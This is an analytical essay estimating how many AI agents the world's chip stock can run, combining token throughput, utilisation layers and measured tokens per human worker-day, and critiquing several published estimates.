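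Potential demand is much larger than present traffic. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Epoch AI warns that the chips would struggle to supply this with inputs of 128,000 tokens. But it derived the range from the companies' figures by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, and at that ratio the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second. That would cover even the top of the range, but leave only a third of the capacity for everyone else.

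Thompson estimates that the world's 8.3 billion people speak and write the equivalent of 176 trillion tokens a day, not counting what they think. The Nvidia racks could produce ten times as much with short requests, but only a quarter as much with the longest inputs. Thompson projected that AI models would produce more than people do by June 2026. Applying his assumed ratio to Exponential View's estimate gives about 110 trillion output tokens a day, so the models were probably still producing less than people in the spring.

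In late October, Google's APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, gave the figure for October 2025 as 7 billion. *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*, a news agency report in TechCentral.ie, wrongly gives the 32 billion as the traffic of Google's AI models in general. That would be only 46 trillion tokens a day, less than half of what Google was already processing in May. The APIs handled 19 billion tokens a minute in May. If the rest of Google's traffic grew at the same rate as the APIs', the company was processing about 2 billion tokens a second by late October.

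These figures also suggest that demand is growing more slowly than the roughly tenfold a year that Epoch AI estimated for both Google and the world. According to Google's own figures, its total traffic rose sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and its API traffic rose about 4.6-fold in the year to October.

### Tokens per gigawatt

The supply can also be estimated by multiplying the power that AI data centres use by the number of tokens each gigawatt can produce. This method is attractive because a large data centre's power is often public while its chips are not. However, the estimate is only as reliable as the figure for tokens per gigawatt, and published values differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

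The lowest figure comes from a March keynote by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the company's GTC conference (Huang, 2026, *Transcript*). He described how much more a one-gigawatt data centre could produce after two years of new hardware. The transcript garbles the numbers as "2 million to 700,000,350 times", but he must have meant a 350-fold rise, from 2 million to 700 million. He called this a token generation rate, so the unit is presumably tokens per second. The 2 million is therefore the starting point, presumably for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100, and is the wrong figure to apply to the data centres of 2026.

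Converting Epoch AI's results to the same unit requires an assumption about power. If a rack and its share of the cooling and other equipment use 200 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs 5,000 racks. This fits Huang's remark in the same keynote, which equated thousands of racks a week with several gigawatts a month.

A third estimate uses the energy each token takes. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov's *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a middle value of 0.0005 watt-hours (1.8 joules) per output token, within a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours. They took the range from earlier work by Epoch AI, so their estimate is not a fully independent check.

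| Basis | Output tokens per second per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Huang, starting point | 2 million |
| Huang, after two years of new hardware | 700 million |
| Epoch AI, 128,000 input tokens | 50 million |
| Epoch AI, 25,000 input tokens | 600 million |
| Epoch AI, 8,000 input tokens | 2 billion |
| Litowitz and colleagues | 140 million to 2.8 billion |

Epoch AI's figure for short requests is 1,000 times Huang's starting point. Newer chips explain part of the gap. Huang said that Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, produces 35 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper, and that SemiAnalysis had measured 50 times as many. Those gains would raise Huang's 2 million to between 70 million and 100 million, above Epoch AI's figure for the longest inputs.

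The remaining factor of 20 to 30 must come from differences in the work the chips are doing. Huang named no model, input length or speed for the 2 million, so the gap can't be divided exactly among them, but any of the three could explain much of it. Elsewhere in the talk he discussed trillion-parameter models, inputs of 100,000 to several million tokens, and premium services that write 400 to 1,000 tokens a second for each user, whereas Epoch AI required only 35 tokens a second. Faster service means smaller batches and less total output, as in the table for one rack, and lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens would by itself reduce output 40-fold.

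Google's traffic shows that 2 million tokens a second per gigawatt is far too low a figure to use here. Even if Google's models write only 130 million tokens a second, they would need 65 gigawatts at that efficiency. All AI in the United States used about 65 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Litowitz and colleagues, an average of only 7.4 gigawatts.

Dividing actual traffic by electricity use gives a similarly low number. Litowitz and colleagues put the world's traffic in mid-2024 at about 1 trillion tokens a day. Divided by the 7.4 gigawatts, that is 1.6 million tokens per second per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure. By their own energy estimate, the same electricity could have produced more than 300 times as many tokens. They suggest that the difference comes from a shortage of installed hardware rather than of energy. But AI data centres had already consumed this electricity, so the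 hardware to use it must have existed. More likely, much of the power went to training and other kinds of AI, or the traffic estimate was too low. Either way, the result measures how people used the chips in 2024 rather than what the chips could do.

Huang prefers to measure output per gigawatt because a data centre cannot easily get more power once it is built. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that this measure hides the up-front cost. He estimates that cost at about $10 billion for a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity, based on what Microsoft spent on a 450-megawatt site. Huang said that a gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion over 15 years before it contains any computers. Under either estimate, a site with enough power still produces no tokens until someone has paid for the chips. An agent count for a given date is therefore more reliable if it starts from installed chips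 and uses the electricity supply as a check.

### The world's stock of chips and its growth

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 21 million H100s, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Roughly 40% of that came from the 3.4 million chips in GB200 and GB300 racks, each about as fast as 2.5 H100s, for a total of 8.5 million H100-equivalents. Denain and colleagues estimated that autumn that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

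If the other 60% were equally good at producing tokens, the world's capacity would be 2.5 times Epoch AI's results, or 50 billion output tokens a second for short requests and 1.25 billion for the longest. The true figures are probably lower, because older chips such as the H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI found that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, as companies installed more chips and each generation improved on the last. The slower of the two limits long-run growth, so Epoch AI expects token capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size with inputs of fixed length. At that rate, the GB200 and GB300 racks and their successors could produce 68 billion tokens a second with short requests by the end of 2026, or 1.7 billion with the longest.

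Nvidia's production plans are consistent with growth on this scale. Huang said in March that the company's suppliers could make thousands of its next-generation Vera Rubin racks a week. At 2,000 a week, they would make 104,000 racks in a year, more than twice the 48,000 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Each new rack is also faster.

For agents, growth may be faster than 3.4-fold. An agent with a long cached history depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is growing faster than arithmetic capacity. Li's later analysis, which looked specifically at agents, found a 4.6-fold rise in one year. But all these growth rates assume that the model stays the same size. If developers moved to a model that needed three times the chip time per token, a 3.4-fold increase in capacity would leave the number of tokens almost unchanged.

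## How much of that capacity is used, and for what

The totals so far apply only if every chip runs language models around the clock. Some chips are still waiting to be installed, many train models or rank advertisements, and those that serve customers have less to do at some hours than at others. Estimators often combine several of these losses into a single percentage called utilisation, which makes it easy to subtract the same loss twice or miss one.

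In the formula for $T$, utilisation and allocation each stand for several quantities:

$$u = e \times h \qquad a = l \times i \times g$$

Efficiency, $e$, is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches while computing. Load, $h$, is the service's average workload as a share of the most it could handle. For allocation, $l$ is the share of running chips used for language models, $i$ is the share of those used for inference, and $g$ is the share of inference that goes to agents. The correction $r$ adjusts the number of chips, $N$, for those that are not running yet.

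### Counting a loss twice, or not at all

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock of chips from its AI use. It starts with an estimate that Chinese inference would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running non-stop. Dividing this by 55%, the utilization rate of inference chips, and adding a training cluster of 128,000 gives about 558,000. Dividing that by 20%, the share of the whole fleet operating at a given moment, gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

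But an inference chip that is idle between requests isn't operating either, so the 20% seems to include idle time that the 55% already covered. If the training cluster is busy 80% of the time, as ChinaTalk assumed, about 339,000 chips are at work. Dividing that by 20% gives only 1.7 million. A colleague's separate count of chips came to 2.7 million, so the close match between the two estimates may be luck.

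Readers can easily make the opposite mistake, leaving out $h$ completely, if they take "used" to mean "busy" in Epoch AI's figures for the chips each AI company uses. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if it is available to the company, even if it is sometimes idle.

Epoch AI's results for Nvidia's racks already include the efficiency $e$, because the group adjusted them to match hardware tests. Multiplying them by a utilisation of 30% would therefore count the efficiency loss twice. Li's index of agent capacity does need this correction, because it describes what the hardware could do in theory. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 running Kimi K3 reached about half the speed the index implies.

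### Chips that are not running yet

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the world's AI chips, counts chips once they are ready for installation, whether or not they are online. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but these are probably a small share of the total because the stock is growing so fast.

Fast growth also means that even a short delay between selling chips and running them leaves a large share of the stock unused. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running by then if chips take one quarter to come online, or 12 million if they take two.

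There is little direct evidence on the delay between delivery and use. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that it took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Many GB200 racks reportedly sat unused for months in early 2025 because of overheating. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 1.5 to 6 months, and estimates that 74% of Meta's chips were running at the end of 2025, with a range of 62% to 91%.

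### Which companies use the chips

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five leading developers. The last column below divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, the number running if we assume a delay of one quarter.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
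| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five companies had 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone had 22%, which would rise to 30% if only 12 million chips were running. These figures agree with Epoch AI's finding in May that the three used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five probably used less than half.

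The figures for the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not quite comparable. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add as much as 25%. Anthropic's figure includes such chips because Anthropic pays for them.

Much of the remaining 62% also runs language models, for smaller developers and for companies that host open models, but some does unrelated work. Google gives about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, whose customers can use it for anything. Meta uses about half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody has a good figure for $l$. Counting only the five developers gives about 40%, and 80% seems a generous upper value.

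### Training, research and paying customers

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and about half for research and training, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, research and training had taken the larger share. Denain and colleagues used a similar figure for inference, 44%.

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to a calculation from the company's accounts in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue grew 14-fold and Anthropic said that customers wanted more than it could supply, so lack of demand doesn't explain the smaller share.

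However, 27% is too low for inference as a whole. Free access to Claude accounted for as much as another 7%, and Anthropic records its employees' use of Claude under research and development. An agent that writes code for Anthropic's researchers is doing inference, but its chips are counted in the same category as training. This matters a great deal for a count of agents, because AI companies are among their heaviest users.

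### Peak hours and quiet hours

A service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some are free at other times. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025. The company's two main models occupied 278 nodes (servers with eight chips each) at the peak and 226.75 on average, or 82% of the peak.

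DeepSeek may have used the other 18% for training at night, when nodes were free. If so, those hours already count as training, and subtracting training's share of chip time and then multiplying by 82% would remove them twice.

More recent data show a deeper drop at night. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers two weeks of requests to an agent platform with more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the chips' measured utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%, and they still drew 80% of their daytime power.

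The two results are compatible if utilisation here has its usual technical meaning, the share of time a chip is running anything at all. A chip generating text for ten users can show the same utilisation as one generating text for a hundred, because it has to read the model's parameters from memory either way. Some chips may also have run other jobs at night. For an agent count, $h$ has to be based on output, so neither 74.8% nor 61.4% is the right value. If night lasts eight hours and requests are of similar size day and night, average weekday output is about 73% of the daytime level, which may itself be well below capacity.

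### How much of the inference is agent work

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's agent, Codex, wrote 99.8% of its weekly internal output tokens. The average employee got more than 85% of their tokens from Codex, compared with less than 10% until August 2025. The company-wide share is higher because people who use Codex heavily produce far more tokens than people who mostly chat.

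OpenAI's employees build these tools and have easy access to them, so the public's share is surely lower. At the other extreme, The Neuron, an AI newsletter, assumed that 3% of the world's tokens go to autonomous work. Neither number measures $g$ for the world.

The share also depends on which tokens one counts. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median request had about 70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and most of the input came from the cache. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.1 billion requests over a year on a more general platform, with only 14 input tokens for each output token. Agents with requests like those on the first platform have a larger share of all tokens than of output tokens. The formula uses their share of chip time, which probably lies between the two because so much of the input is cached.

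### From the world's chips to running agents

The world had bought about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, based on Epoch AI's figure of 12 million for mid-2025 and the 2.6-fold growth that Li found over the next year. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, put the total at about 20 million chips. The two figures are consistent if the average chip is about 1.5 times as fast as an H100. Google's chips alone added another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's count.

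The table applies a low and a high value for each layer to the 31 million.

| Layer | Low | High | H100-equivalents left, low | H100-equivalents left, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running ($r$) | 65% | 90% | 20 million | 28 million |
| Language models ($l$) | 40% | 80% | 8.1 million | 22 million |
| Inference ($i$) | 27% | 50% | 2.2 million | 11 million |
| Load ($h$) | 50% | 100% | 1.1 million | 11 million |
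| Agents ($g$) | 3% | 85% | 33,000 | 9.5 million |

The values for running chips correspond to delays of two quarters and half a quarter. A load of 100% is right if the inference share already counts only the hours chips spend on inference, while 01.me uses 50%. The high value for agents assumes that the whole world uses AI the way OpenAI's average employee does.

Epoch AI's results for Nvidia's racks, which already account for efficiency, are equivalent to about 120 output tokens a second per H100-equivalent for agents with long histories and 700 for inputs of 25,000 tokens. Multiplying all the low values gives 4 million tokens a second, and multiplying all the high values gives 6.6 billion. At 100 tokens a second per agent, that is enough to run between 40,000 and 66 million agents at once.

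The true number is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because every layer would have to be at its extreme. The agents' share accounts for more than half of the layers' 290-fold range, measured on a multiplicative scale. That share belongs in a count of the agents running today, but not in a count of how many could run if the chips used for chat and other purposes were switched to agents. Without it, the low values give 1.3 million agents and the high values 78 million.

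### 01.me's 6.8 million

The March 2026 estimate on 01.me is of the second kind. It starts with 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 and assigns 60% of them, or 3.6 million, to inference. These make up 450,000 nodes of eight chips. Each node generates 3,000 tokens a second at its peak, but the post halves this because commercial services keep spare capacity for busy periods. The remaining 1,500 tokens a second support 15 agents at 100 tokens a second each, so the 450,000 nodes run 6.75 million agents, which the post rounds to 6.8 million.

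The estimate of 6 million chips looks low for the whole world. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The 6 million figure is close to the combined total for the five developers in the table, so it makes more sense as a count for the leading AI companies.

The 3,000 tokens a second is a reasonable value for agents, although it too looks low beside some published results. vLLM, a project that develops software for running models, reports 2,200 tokens a second for a single H200, or 17,600 for a node. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per node of H100s. But the LMSYS test used inputs of only 2,000 tokens, and agents read much more. Epoch AI's results imply about 5,600 tokens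 a second per node for inputs of 25,000 tokens, and about 1,000 for long histories.

01.me also checks its result of 6.8 million agents against electricity. It estimates that language-model inference has 10 gigawatts available and each agent needs 650 watts, which gives 15.4 million agents. The post concludes that the world has power to spare, but it more likely counted too few chips. Its 6.8 million agents would draw only 4.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts for all purposes at the end of 2025.

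### From running agents to 40-hour weeks

The post describes each digital employee as working 40 hours a week. But the 6.75 million are agents that run at the same time, and the chips can run all week. Converting by hours, as Li and Bye did, gives:

$$6.75 \text{ million} \times \frac{168}{40} \approx 28 \text{ million}$$

So the same hardware supplies about 28 million full-time equivalents, counting only hours. The original figure would be right only if the chips sat idle every night and weekend and ran at half capacity during working hours. Their average load over the week would be 12%, not the 50% given in the post.

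One of the post's cross-checks mixes the two units. 01.me divides the AI industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year by the price of the tokens one agent writes in 160 hours a month, which gives about 8 million digital employees. These are 40-hour workers, so the comparable number from the hardware is 28 million, not the 6.8 million that the result appears to match.

The same conversion would be wrong for Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI, because that figure already counts three shifts a day and needs adjusting only for weekends. Seven million worker-days every day is 49 million a week, as much as 9.8 million people would work in a five-day week.

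### Whether agents can fill the night

The estimate of 28 million also depends on the 50% being an average over the whole week, which would include the lower load at night. If 50% is instead the daytime load, and load drops at night as much as it did on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the total falls to about 21 million.

Having customers in different time zones does not seem to even out demand. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic from 315,000 users rose and fell every day and every week throughout the year, peaking in the afternoon and evening, Universal Time.

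Agents that start on their own can help even out demand over the day. On the platform of Zheng and colleagues, automatic triggers started 36% of tasks, and these were spread much more evenly over the day than the tasks people started. But the automatic tasks were small. The median one was active for 8 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for tasks people started, and its requests had about half as much input. Most recurring tasks came from jobs that typically repeated at least every half hour, which suggests routine checks rather than long projects. Even with these automatic tasks, requests fell by more than four-fifths at night.

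Longer assignments would fill more of the time. In May 2026, a quarter of the individual Codex users in OpenAI's sample gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. Someone could start such a task in the evening and check it in the morning, but if the agent needed help overnight, it could easily sit idle until the user woke up. When agents on Zheng and colleagues' platform stopped to ask the user something, the median pause was 47 seconds, and one in a hundred lasted more than 25 minutes.

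The largest developers may have few idle chips for agents to use. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that it shares its computing power across all its work, so chips that customers don't need at night can go to training and research. Running more agents at night would then leave less computing power for training and research.

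## How many tokens equal a day of human work

Published estimates of $d$, the number of tokens per worker-day, range from about 30,000 to more than a billion. They are based on the speed of human speech and thought, the amount of computation a brain performs, or the number of tokens models use on work that takes people a known time.

### Human speech and thought

The simplest approach treats work as a flow of words and counts how many a person gets through in a day. *Counting AGIs* compares several speeds. People type 52 words a minute on average and read 238. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Davidson's 10 tokens a second is a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. (In an interview he said 10 words a second, which would be a third more.)

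| Activity | Speed | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 words a minute | 33,000 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 |
| Reading | 238 words a minute | 152,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 380 words a minute | 240,000 |
| Writing, speaking and thinking (Davidson) | 10 tokens a second | 288,000 |

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's supply at 19 trillion tokens a day, which is equivalent to 570 million workers at typing speed or 66 million at Davidson's speed. Reading speed isn't directly comparable with the others, because what a person reads corresponds to a model's input, and input generally takes less chip time than output.

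All these figures assume that a model needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work, which can be far from true in translation. Suppose a translator produces 3,000 words a day, supposedly thinking 240,000 tokens in that time. A model can write the same translation in about 4,000 tokens, a sixtieth as many. Some reasoning and checking would add to that count, but the model would probably still need far fewer tokens than the translator.

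In debugging, unlike in translation, a model uses more tokens than a person would. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens for every token of human thought. Combined with the translation example, this means the ratio of model tokens to human tokens can differ by a factor of 200 to 2,000 between kinds of work.

This is probably because a model can often choose the right word in a translation without first writing out its reasoning. When looking for a bug, a programmer already remembers much of the program, but an agent has to open the files, read the test results as text and try again after each wrong guess. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents doing coding tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as models that answered a single question about code. We can't predict this difference from human thinking speed, because a programmer thinks at about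 the same speed in both cases.

### The arithmetic of a brain

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs 200 billion FLOP per token, eight hours at that speed comes to

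$$d = \frac{10^{15} \times 28{,}800}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 1.44 \times 10^{8}$$

or 144 million tokens. That is 600 times the figure for thinking speed, so the same chips supply only a six-hundredth as many workers. A model writing 240,000 tokens in eight hours performs less than $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, which is very little arithmetic by the standard of Carlsmith's brain.

A model ten times larger would have a brain-day of 14 million tokens, but the number of workers would not change, because the same chips would produce only a tenth as many tokens. The brain figure is therefore convenient for forecasts about models whose size nobody knows yet.

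But Carlsmith estimated what would be enough "given the right software", which he thought might be very hard to create. A task may need less arithmetic than that. A person might take five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the brain performs $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations in that time, while a chip needs only a handful to do the multiplication. The brain is also seeing, keeping its balance and doing much else that a translation or a spreadsheet doesn't require. With poor software, though, a machine could use more arithmetic than a brain and still fail.

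Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is very uncertain. Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off includes an example in which he assumed that a human-level AI would need $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Using that number instead would cut any count of AI workers to a tenth.

### How many copies could the training cluster run?

Several early estimates used these figures to work out how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run on the computing power that had trained it, which is a different question from Epoch AI's or 01.me's. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, estimated several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed on the clusters he projected for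 about 2027.

Davidson's calculation for GPT-4 shows what determines the answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, three times as many as running the model. If the developer trained the model on $D$ tokens over $t$ seconds, the same chips can therefore process $3D/t$ tokens a second. At a human pace of $r$ tokens a second, the number of copies is

$$\frac{3D}{t \times r}$$

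Davidson assumed 500 billion parameters and 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so $D$ was 10 trillion tokens. With 115 days of training and a pace of 10 tokens a second, the formula gives his figure of 300,000 copies.

The number of copies a training cluster can run depends on the amount of training data, not on the number of parameters. A larger model takes more computing power to run, but a cluster that can train it in the same time is proportionally larger. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each be trained on ten times as much data as the model before, so he estimated 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

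Karnofsky divided a total amount of computation, not a rate, so his answer is in copy-years. By Davidson's figures, the computation that trained GPT-4 could run about 95,000 copies for a year. To get several hundred million copy-years, Karnofsky must have had in mind a system whose ratio of training computation to running computation was thousands of times higher than GPT-4's. If that training took 100 days, the cluster that did it could run more than a billion copies at once.

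Davidson's training cluster is much smaller than the fleets in the later estimates. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 did almost 40 times as much arithmetic per second. This is partly why Davidson estimated 300,000 workers and Epoch AI estimated 7 million. Aschenbrenner also based his estimate on the AI companies' inference fleets, which he expected to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reached human level.

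*Counting AGIs* defends the smaller numerator by arguing that rival companies would compete for any other chips, or that governments would restrict access to them. The first reason is weak, because a company with human-level AI could probably outbid everyone except another company that had it. Whoever got the chips would run human-level AI on them, so the number of workers in the world would be about the same.

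The essay also uses several methods to estimate what the chips could do. This table shows its results for 2030 if a worker needs tokens at human reading speed. Where the essay's summary uses Davidson's speed instead, the results are recalculated at reading speed. Each column assumes a different number of AI tokens for each token a human would use.

| Assumption about computing power | 1 token | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
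|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training | 131,000 | 13,000 | 131 |
| Each copy needs as much arithmetic as a brain | 22 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 |
| One company owns 102 million H100-equivalents | 50 million | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 15 billion | 1.5 billion | 15 million |

*Counting AGIs* calls the adjustment across the columns "capabilities per token". A value of 0.1 means the AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work. The essay's formula divides by this number, which would make weaker models more numerous, but its tables apply it correctly. The adjustment fits the brain method badly because that method doesn't count tokens.

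The choice between typing speed and Davidson's speed changes the results by a factor of about ten. The assumed capability per token changes them by a factor of 1,000 in this table and 10,000 in the essay's full range, which the essay had no measurements to narrow. Measuring token use on real tasks removes the need to assume a value, because the count already includes the tokens a model uses on mistakes and unnecessary steps.

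### Tokens used on measured tasks

RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that Chan and colleagues used, provided one of the first such measurements in November 2024. In an eight-hour run, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. The tokens cost about $123, while the researchers paid a human expert $1,855 on average. Agents did better than people when both had small time budgets, and worse when both had large ones. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

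The broadest measurement from 2026 is *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it compares the time each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. Token use rose roughly in line with human time. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

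These figures are only orders of magnitude, and they rise more steeply than the trend AISI fitted to its data. In that trend, token use grows as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A 40-hour week should therefore take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. If a week took 1 billion tokens, an hour would take at least 25 million.

Two of AISI's other results give a more usable figure for the tokens in a day of work. The first is a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Using AISI's exponents to scale that budget down to eight hours gives 12 million to 16 million tokens.

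The second covers shorter cybersecurity tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models solved tasks that take a person about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million, they solved tasks of about 14 hours. That is 10 million tokens per eight hours of human work for the shorter tasks and 29 million for the longer ones. Both figures are upper limits, because many runs finish before using the full budget. Budgets of this kind include input, output and reasoning tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

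Office work seems to take a similar number. SemiAnalysis published the cost of having Claude Opus 4.7 do some of its analysts' tasks, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards, which would take a person between 1 and 20 hours. It also calculated that it paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens.

A reader combined the two figures to correct a 2026 estimate of AI's future electricity use, which had assumed 40 million to 1,300 million tokens per worker-day. The reader estimated by eye from SemiAnalysis's table that doing eight hours of analyst work with an agent costs $7 to $30, or 7 million to 30 million tokens. The estimate's author then lowered the central value from about 140 million to around 10 million. Both ranges count every kind of token, so the drop doesn't come from a difference in what was counted. The correction is based on a few tasks that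 one firm chose to give an agent, presumably because the agent was good at them.

*MirrorCode*, a test Epoch AI built with METR, gives models much larger projects, in which they have to recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. At SemiAnalysis's average price, $251 buys about 250 million tokens, or 3 million to 25 million per working day of the engineer's time.

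This project was unusually well suited to an agent. The agent could run the original program as often as it needed to check what the output should be, whereas most engineers have to find out what their customers want. The model may also have seen gotree's code in training. Epoch AI found that models also succeeded on programs they did not seem to have memorised, but it couldn't rule out that memorisation helped.

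### Which of these tokens to count

The 2026 measurements come from different kinds of work, but most fall between 3 million and 30 million tokens per worker-day. Those totals include cached input, which most published figures for token supply exclude.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on questions about an archive of scanned financial records, shows how much a token count depends on which tokens are included. In an average attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 16,000 tokens. It processed about 169,000 in full, counting its output, new input and input it saved for reuse. Including the cached tokens it reread, the total was 2.5 million. An estimator could use any of these three counts, and the largest is about 150 times the smallest.

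Models also differ in the share of tokens they process in full, which the totals don't show. Gemini 4 Argon handled 4.3 million tokens per attempt, about 1.5 times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol, but it processed eight times as many in full.

SemiAnalysis gives enough detail to split its analysts' work the same way. Its agents read 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache. The table uses 90%.

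| Work that takes a person eight hours | Output tokens | Tokens processed in full | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024, eight hours of agent time) | 0.5 million | not known | 29.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis's analyst work | 23,000–100,000 | 0.7–3.1 million | 7–30 million |
| Rebuilding gotree | not known | not known | 3–25 million |
| The Last Ones | not known | not known | 12–16 million or more |

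Epoch AI based its estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI partly on hardware, so the estimate is closest to a count of tokens processed in full. Dividing it by the middle column's figures for analyst work gives 6 million to 26 million workers, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million fairly well. Dividing by output tokens alone would give 190 million to over 800 million, and dividing by all tokens would give 0.6 million to 2.7 million.

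An agent doing a day of analyst work writes about one to three times as much as a person could type in eight hours. The figures for typing and inner monologue may therefore be reasonable for what an agent writes, at least in office work, but they are much too low for what it has to process. The brain's 144 million tokens are at least 46 times what these agents processed in full.

### Does a day take eight times as many tokens as an hour?

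Most measured tasks are shorter or longer than a day, so the estimator has to scale their token counts to an eight-hour day. If tokens grow as human time to the power $b$, a day-long task takes $8^b$ times as many tokens as an hour-long one. AISI's exponents of 0.7 and 1.0 give factors of 4.3 and 8.

*Think Fast* (2026) compared how long people take to answer questions with how many reasoning tokens the questions require, and found steeper growth. Questions that took people ten times as long required about 15 times as many tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work would require about 11.5 times as many tokens as one hour. In contrast, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time on a collection of maths problems that people solve by programming.

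The largest of these factors is less than three times the smallest. That error is small compared with the 150-fold difference between kinds of token, as long as the estimator doesn't scale from minutes to weeks.

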